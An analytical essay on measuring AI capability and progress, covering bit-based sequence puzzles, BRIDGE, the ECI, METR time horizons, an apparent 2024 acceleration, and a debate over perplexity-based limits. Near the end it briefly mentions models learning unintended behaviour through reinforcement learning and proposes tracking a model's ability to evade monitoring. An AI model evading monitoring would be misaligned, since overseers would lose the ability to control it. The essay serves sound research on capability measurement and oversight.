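The fitting method also favours a common zero. For every real puzzle, Hernández-Orallo adds two artificial successes at zero bits, which pull each curve towards 100% there. On Qwen3-14B, leaving these out changes each model's capability by at most 6 bits. He doesn't report the same check for Qwen3-8B, where it matters more. The hardest puzzle on that machine is at 190 bits, and the strongest models succeeded on at least about 80% of the puzzles in every group. Six models have fitted capabilities above 190 bits, which were obtained by extending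 an assumed curve beyond the data. The factor of 1.46 depends partly on these six values.

The difficulties of individual puzzles on different machines are far from proportional. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning have 28 certified puzzles in common. One has a difficulty of 12 bits on Qwen3-14B and 103 on Phi-4-reasoning, while another has 97 and 12. Across all 28, the correlation between the published difficulties is only 0.49. Most of these puzzles are easy, which tends to lower the correlation, but a change of unit would not raise some difficulties this much while lowering others. Capabilities agree much better because each averages over many puzzles, and because all three sets of capabilities come from the same models' answers to overlapping sets of puzzles.

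Spread should be proportional too, since it has the same unit as capability. A simple measure of spread is the distance over which a model's success falls from two thirds to one third. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, this distance is 55 bits on Qwen3-14B and 35 on Phi-4-reasoning. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it is 35 and 54. These figures are rough because there are so few puzzles, but which model appears more general depends on the machine used.

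### Constants, zeros and powers

Under the theorem about computer languages, measurements on two machines can differ by up to a constant, and adding a constant would change their ratios. In the data, the gap between the two Qwen machines grows with capability, from 34 bits for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 79 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol, which looks more like a multiplying factor than an added constant. But if the theorem applies, the gap can't grow forever, so the proportionality must fail at some higher difficulty.

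The theorem may not apply when a language model determines the number of bits in a description. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes predictors that combine many hypotheses and give more weight to those with shorter descriptions. To encode any data, such a predictor needs at most a fixed number of bits more than any of its component hypotheses. For example, the gap for a component with a weight of 10% is at most log₂(10) = 3.32 bits, and the measured gap in one such system was 3.316. According to the paper, language models are not predictors of this kind. Without a similar guarantee, two language models could differ by any amount in the number of bits they assign to the same description.

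In practice, no puzzle has a difficulty of zero, either. Qwen3-14B continued 15 of the puzzles with no description at all, so their descriptions added nothing to their difficulty. But it still needed at least a few hundred tokens to answer, so the easiest puzzle has a difficulty of 8 bits. The minimum would be higher for a machine that used more tokens. On the published scale, GPT-5.6 Sol is 16 times as capable as Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the easiest puzzle were set to zero, their capabilities would be 152 and 2 bits, a ratio of 76.

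Even perfect proportionality wouldn't determine the scale's spacing. If every capability on one machine is 1.46 times the capability on another, the squares of the capabilities are also proportional, with a factor of 2.13, and so are the square roots. The test therefore can't show whether the right unit is a bit, a squared bit or the square root of a bit, and the choice affects whether progress appears to be accelerating. The test does favour bits over the number of search steps, because the numbers of steps are not proportional. A gain of one bit on Qwen3-14B doubles the number of steps, while the corresponding gain of 1.46 bits on Qwen3-8B multiplies it by 2.75.

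### Are equal steps in search equal steps in capability?

Each additional bit of difficulty doubles the computation needed for a universal search, and Hernández-Orallo argues that this makes bits a sound way to measure the pace of AI progress. But AI models don't solve these puzzles by universal search, so an additional bit need not double a model's own effort. At GPT-5.6 Sol's capability of 160 bits, the search would take about 10⁴⁸ steps, while the model could use at most 16,000 tokens, or about 2¹⁴.

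Bits might instead measure how far a model's knowledge and insight narrow the search. If a model solves a 160-bit puzzle in 2¹⁴ steps, it has in effect eliminated all but one in 2¹⁴⁶ of the possibilities. Each bit then stands for halving the possibilities once more, so equal differences on the scale have a clear meaning. But this scale, like the logit, treats equal ratios as equal amounts, and someone who cares about the work a model can do may prefer another standard.

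Adding up the bits in a puzzle may also overstate how much searching a solver has to do. Suppose a sequence alternates between two patterns that each take 20 bits to specify. Searching for both at once takes 2⁴⁰ guesses. But a solver that notices the alternation can find and check each pattern separately, which takes 2 × 2²⁰ = 2²¹ guesses, or 21 bits of search instead of 40. The colours and the numbers in the snooker puzzle can be solved separately in this way, but a solver can't tell whether any of the arithmetic steps are right until all of them are. Two puzzles with the same number of bits can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for any solver that can break problems into parts.

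A short rule can also be nearly impossible to discover. The output of a good cipher looks random to anyone who doesn't know the rule, even if the rule fits in one line. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that such a puzzle would get far too low a difficulty rating. His test mostly avoids the problem because the reference machines can't compute ciphers, so they can't certify those puzzles.

The models' results give mixed evidence on whether bits work as an additive unit. If success depended only on capability minus difficulty, as in the Rasch model, every model's success rate would fall from two thirds to one third over the same number of bits. On Phi-4-reasoning's scale, this distance ranges from 35 to 54 bits across the ten larger models with no clear trend, which is roughly what an additive unit requires. On Qwen3-14B's scale, it rises from about 35 bits for the weakest of the ten to more than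 60 for the strongest, and is usually around two fifths of the model's capability. The distances would be more nearly equal on a logarithmic scale, where going from 40 to 80 bits is as large a step as going from 80 to 160. The artificial successes at zero may explain part of the rise, since they make the curves of stronger models fall more gradually.

The original C-test also left open how much a step in difficulty is worth. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) gives a scoring formula that multiplies the success rate at each difficulty h by hᵉ, with the exponent e chosen by the tester. With e = 0, someone who solves everything up to difficulty 20 scores twice as much as someone who solves everything up to 10. With e = 1, the scores are 210 and 55, nearly four times as much. Hernández-Orallo considered it intuitive to give harder tasks at least as much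 weight as easier ones, but that does not determine how much more they should get.

As a further check, Hernández-Orallo proposes comparing capability in bits with the logarithm of the computing power used to train and run each model. If every doubling of computing power added the same number of bits, the unit would correspond to something developers can measure and control. The gain per doubling could instead rise or fall along the scale, and it might differ between kinds of task.

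So far the test covers only sequences, and its rules are in English and draw mostly on Western culture. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as the next step. A game's difficulty would depend on the complexity of the simplest strategy that plays it well enough, so a game with elaborate rules would be easy if always moving to the right wins it. Testers would have to search for that strategy in every game, and if they missed it, they would overestimate the game's difficulty.

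## Do the scales agree, and can they show how fast AI improves?

Researchers often check one scale of difficulty or capability by plotting it against another. If the points fall on a straight line, equal steps on one scale correspond to equal steps on the other, but both scales could still be unevenly spaced in the same way. For example, two mercury thermometers will agree even if mercury expands unevenly. Agreement between a mercury thermometer and an alcohol one is better evidence of even spacing, because the two liquids are unlikely to expand unevenly in exactly the same way.

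A high correlation between two scales is weak evidence that a straight line relates them. The numbers from 1 to 10 have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares, although the steps between the squares grow from 3 to 19. Nearly all measures of AI models rise from year to year, so almost any two will correlate strongly. The C-test's successor and the ECI have a correlation of 0.87, which leaves enough scatter that a bend in the relationship would be hard to see.

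### BRIDGE: AI results against human time

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, February 2026) compared task difficulties estimated from AI results with the time people take. It pooled successes and failures from METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (professional work from 44 occupations) and Cybench (security challenges). The data cover more than a hundred AI models and agents, most of which had attempted only SWE-bench, and include results for 51% of the possible pairs of task and model. A model counted as solving one of METR's tasks if it succeeded in at least half its attempts.

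Liu and colleagues fitted a model with a separate slope for each task. They then took METR's tasks, for which human times exist, and fitted a straight line:

log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, so a doubling of time equals 0.85 units. The line explains 81% of the variation in log time, but the remaining scatter is large. If the tasks' lengths have a standard deviation of four doublings, the unexplained 19% of the variance is a standard deviation of 1.7 doublings, and errors of a factor of three in predicted time would be common.

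The fitted difficulties don't use human times, so they didn't have to form a straight line against the logarithm of time. The line is evidence that the logistic model and the logarithm of time space these tasks in roughly the same way. Nguyen and Fithian's nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a reason to call the match rough. But the line can't show that either spacing is right, because multiplicative scales describe the same data equally well. Exponentiating both sides makes human time proportional to exponentiated difficulty raised to the power 0.82.

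Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a linear relationship. They argue that if capability grows exponentially, the log-odds of success rise linearly, so difficulty must be linear in the logarithm of human time. The last step works only if the exponentially growing quantity is human time. That is METR's trend, which the study later reproduces, so the argument adds little to the fit.

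Another complication is that the slopes differ. The typical slope is 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval's, so each additional unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by about 50 on METR's tasks and by about 3 on GDPval's.

### How well BRIDGE predicts

The line can be used to predict, from AI results alone, how long humans would take on tasks that nobody has timed. Human annotators had sorted the SWE-bench tasks into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours. The median prediction rose with each band, and the predictions matched the bands better than the ones Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the task descriptions.

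On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the time the first solvers took. The predictions are less accurate than this suggests, because they explain only 45% of the variation in the actual times. Unless the few misses were very large, the actual times must vary little. By a rough calculation, predicting the same middling time for every challenge would put about four in five predictions within a factor of two. Liu and colleagues also left out every challenge that no model solved, since the difficulty of such tasks can't be estimated reliably.

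BRIDGE can also estimate a time horizon for an AI model that never attempted METR's tasks. For the best models of late 2025, it estimates about two hours at 50% success and 40 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon doubles about every six months, compared with seven in METR's original estimate. Liu and colleagues call this independent validation, which is partly right because the newest models' results come entirely from other benchmarks. However, the scale is still calibrated with METR's human completion times.

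The levels agree less well than the growth rates. BRIDGE ranks Claude Opus 4.5 first, with a horizon of about two hours, while METR's current suite gives it 4 hours 53 minutes. If BRIDGE's horizons were too short by the same factor for every model, the spacing between models would be unaffected, but we can't tell from one model whether that is the case. The ECI also orders the models differently, with Gemini 3 Pro first. Liu and colleagues suspect that this is because the mix of benchmarks is different.

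### The ECI and time horizons

Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores, on which the ECI is based, rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of METR's horizons. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the ECI rose by 23.9 points and the horizon rose from 4 minutes to 137, or 5.1 doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about 4.7 ECI points.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier models improve by about 0.6 of the original units a year, as much as GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5. That improvement was 13.1 ECI points, which at 4.7 points per doubling means the time horizon doubles every 130 days. METR's data give about 129 days. The conversion to ECI points relies on two models, so the estimate is less precise than this close match suggests, but the two trends are clearly compatible.

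Agreement between the two scales is weaker evidence for a common unit the more their methods have in common. Both methods fit a logistic curve, so if that curve is wrong in a way that distorts both scales alike, the scales will still agree.

However, the curve determines all the distances on the ECI. On METR's scale, the distances come from timing people and taking logarithms, and the curve only locates the point where success crosses 50%. So a wrong curve would probably distort the ECI more than the horizons, which makes their agreement some evidence that both are right. The curve can still distort horizons, because results on short tasks can shift the point where it crosses 50%, as they did for Opus 4.6.

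The two scales also measure many of the same skills in the same AI models. Both rely heavily on programming and multi-step reasoning, which developers have worked hard to improve. Two scales built from the same few skills could agree and still misrepresent how capable AI is at everything else.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. It treats these findings as consistent. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes on practice tasks.

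If the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon were exactly linearly related, both would speed up by the same percentage at the same time. Multiplying a scale by a constant multiplies the speeds before and after the acceleration by that constant, and adding a constant changes neither speed. Accelerations of 90% and 40%, six months apart, therefore imply that either the relation is not linear or the estimates are imprecise. Imprecision is quite possible, because only a few record-setting models determine each trend.

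Lewis argues that the acceleration may come from the tests. Benchmarks released since 2024 have steeper slopes than earlier ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Steeper slopes alone shouldn't make the ECI speed up, because the fit allows for each benchmark's slope, but they would if the fit underestimated them. With its penalty on large values, the fit makes the newer slopes 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. Without the penalty, it suggests they are twice as steep. If they are, the index overstates gains on the newer benchmarks by a third, and the 90% acceleration shrinks to roughly 43%. On this rough calculation, the penalty could explain about half the acceleration.

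A change in the mix of skills tested could produce the rest. Imagine an index of knowledge and reasoning in which AI models gain a steady 5 points a year in knowledge and 15 in reasoning. While the benchmarks are 80% knowledge, the index rises by 7 points a year. When they become 80% reasoning, it rises by 13, an 86% acceleration even though models are not improving faster in either skill.

Lewis thinks something similar happened to time horizons, because METR's suite switches from short single actions to longer tasks at about the level models reached in 2024. If so, the ECI and the horizons both show the acceleration because both began to measure reasoning models with reasoning tests, and their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

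Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures it analysed: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and a combined index of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth, WeirdML, showed none. Lewis thinks this supports his explanation, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a gentle slope and so involves no switch from old tests to new ones. He also thinks the bend in the mathematics index is smaller than the ECI's. Only one benchmark in that index predates 2024, and its slope is 30% to 40% gentler than the others'.

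This evidence is thin. One benchmark can miss an acceleration if its tasks don't test the skills that improved, and reasoning models may have sped up progress in mathematics and coding while other skills kept improving at the same rate as before. Lewis calls his case far from conclusive. Neither Epoch AI nor METR appears to have published a direct reply to it. The best test would be to run models from before and after 2024 on one broad, fixed set of tasks that is neither too easy nor too hard for any of them.

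Even then, the answer would depend on the unit. Measured in minutes, the growth of time horizons has been accelerating for as long as it has been exponential.

### Test performance and capability

Lewis also raises an objection that better data can't remove. Even if someone built a set of benchmarks with equal slopes that passed every cancellation test, the unit would be the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which is usually not what people want to know when they ask how capable a model is. An AI model that wins 999 of every 1,000 programming contests against another has odds of 999 to 1, or 6.9 logits, but few people would call it a thousand times better at programming. Similarly, running speed is measured on a ratio scale and helps a footballer, but nobody thinks that running 10% faster makes a footballer 10% better.

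How much a logit matters depends on what the model is used for. The table shows a model's chance of finishing a 50-step job, where every step must go right, at different levels of reliability per step. That reliability rises by about 2.3 logits from each row to the next.

| Success on one step | Log-odds | Success on the whole job | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.5% | |
| 99% | 4.6 | 61% | 60 points |
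| 99.9% | 6.9 | 95% | 35 points |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 99.5% | 4 points |

The first two improvements provide almost all the value for this job. If the job had 5,000 steps, they would be nearly worthless, and the last improvement would raise the chance of success from under 1% to about 61%. No single rescaling of the log-odds can therefore reflect how much each improvement is worth for both jobs.

The gap between test and capability is smallest in games, where being good mostly means winning. But even in chess, winning is an imperfect measure of skill. The best programs never lose to people, so their odds of winning have no clear upper limit, though few would call them infinitely better. Against one another, they would nearly always draw from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers start them from unbalanced positions. This makes the results vary more but tests a slightly different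 skill.

One could give up the idea of "capability" and speak only of particular measurements, but Lewis doesn't go that far. People can often rank differences as well as amounts. For example, most would agree that the gap in how democratic North Korea and the United States are is larger than the gap between the United States and Iceland. Such judgements carry more information than a ranking of amounts alone, and a scale that contradicted them would be bad. But they are rough, and people disagree much more about AI than about North Korea.

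### Thermometers, predictions and money

Temperature once had the same problem. Mercury freezes in severe cold and alcohol boils in moderate heat. Between those limits, equal steps on a mercury thermometer are not always equal on an alcohol one. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* how scientists overcame this by improving theory and measurement together, without a true scale to start from.

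One of the steps he describes, comparing instruments of the same type with one another, would work for AI. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault did this with thermometers. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed even when they held air of different densities. This counted against mercury without anyone needing to know the true temperature. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, so that the definition no longer depended on any one substance.

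Researchers could apply Regnault's test by splitting the benchmarks into two groups, computing a capability index from each and checking whether both give the same relative distances between models. Ho and colleagues did something similar when they dropped benchmarks at random, but the remaining sets overlapped heavily. A mismatch would show that the size of the index's steps depends on the choice of benchmarks, though a match wouldn't prove that the steps are equal.

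Lewis is somewhat hopeful because AI models don't get tired, evaluators can reset them, and prediction error falls very regularly as computing power increases. That regularity might one day support a theory of capability, as heat engines did for temperature. But he expects measuring capability to be harder than measuring temperature was. Thermometers differed by small distortions, while a steady rise on one AI scale is an exponential on another. AI also has nothing like the freezing and boiling points of water, which every thermometer maker could use to check a scale.

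A scale can also be justified by its predictions, and the ECI and BRIDGE both predict reasonably well. But prediction alone can't determine which unit to use, because anyone who stretches a scale can adjust the prediction formula to match. Simplicity can be a reason to prefer one unit. If capability measured in logits had straight-line relations with computing power, human time and economic output, while every other unit needed a different curve for each, researchers would have a good reason to use logits. So far they have found only a few relations that are approximately straight lines.

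Lewis suggests that economic measures may be the least bad summary. The amount customers will pay for an upgrade shows how much they value the difference between the models, though not how much more capable the new one is. Someone worried about cyberattacks can look at incidents and insurance premiums. These figures have clear units and concern things people already care about, but much besides capability affects them. Businesses take years to reorganise around a new tool, and competition can drive down a model's price even as the model improves. Lewis notes that AI companies' revenue and investment are growing roughly exponentially, while effects on employment remain hard to detect.

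### Perplexity as a limit on capability

The choice of measure became a practical matter in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with developers proving their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*), but didn't say where the first limit should be.

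Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −log₂(p), where p is the probability assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss. If p is always 1/8, the loss is 3 bits per token and the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers usually measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text.

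The bit has most of the properties that other scales of capability lack. Each bit of improvement doubles the geometric mean probability that the model gives to the correct token. Bits add when two texts are joined, because the total is the length of the file if the model were used to compress them. Zero bits means perfect prediction. Perplexity carries the same information on a multiplicative scale, so equal falls from 3 bits to 2 and from 2 bits to 1 become unequal falls in perplexity, from 8 to 4 and from 4 to 2.

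But the unit measures how well a model predicts a particular set of texts. Part of any text is unpredictable even in principle, and nobody knows how much. A fall in loss from 1.0 to 0.9 is a tenth of the way to perfect prediction, but it is half of the way to the lowest achievable loss if that is 0.8.

OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The curve measures prediction in equal units but doesn't show how much capability each unit brings, so we can't tell from it whether capability also sped up sevenfold. The fit has no break in 2024, but this is only weak evidence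 against an acceleration driven by reinforcement learning, because pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning.

That omission is central to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the reply by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. His examples use Anthropic's capability index, which gives GPT-4.5 nearly the same score as the ECI does. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on this index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply.

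Disagreement about order is a more serious problem than unequal steps. To apply a limit, a developer only has to know whether a model is above or below it, not by how much. But the two scales put GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders, and stretching either scale can't change that. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also objects that developers could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. He adds that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models learn unintended behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of the first problem. A model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, although it might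 be extremely capable. They still favour the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits, if independent auditors check for such tricks.

Pachocki himself had listed advances outside pretraining as a difficulty, along with the unknown floor and the problem of comparing developers. Comparing developers is a serious problem at present because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data in their own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of their curves are therefore comparable. Even comparing shapes assumes that loss on one company's data is a straight-line function of loss on the other's. If it isn't, progress in the same model series could appear to speed up on one company's data but not on the other's. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared data set, which would solve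 this problem.

Perplexity does have an advantage over limits on computing power. A commenter from METR notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power would miss that progress, but the loss reflects it.

Altman and Brockman aim to limit how much smarter than people AI becomes. That requires a scale that measures distances as well as order and includes people. But how well a person predicts the next token of a program is a poor measure of how capable that person is.

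Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Overall capability would again need an index like the ECI. The research speed-up has a more natural unit, because a laboratory that does a year's work in six months is working twice as fast, but someone still has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.
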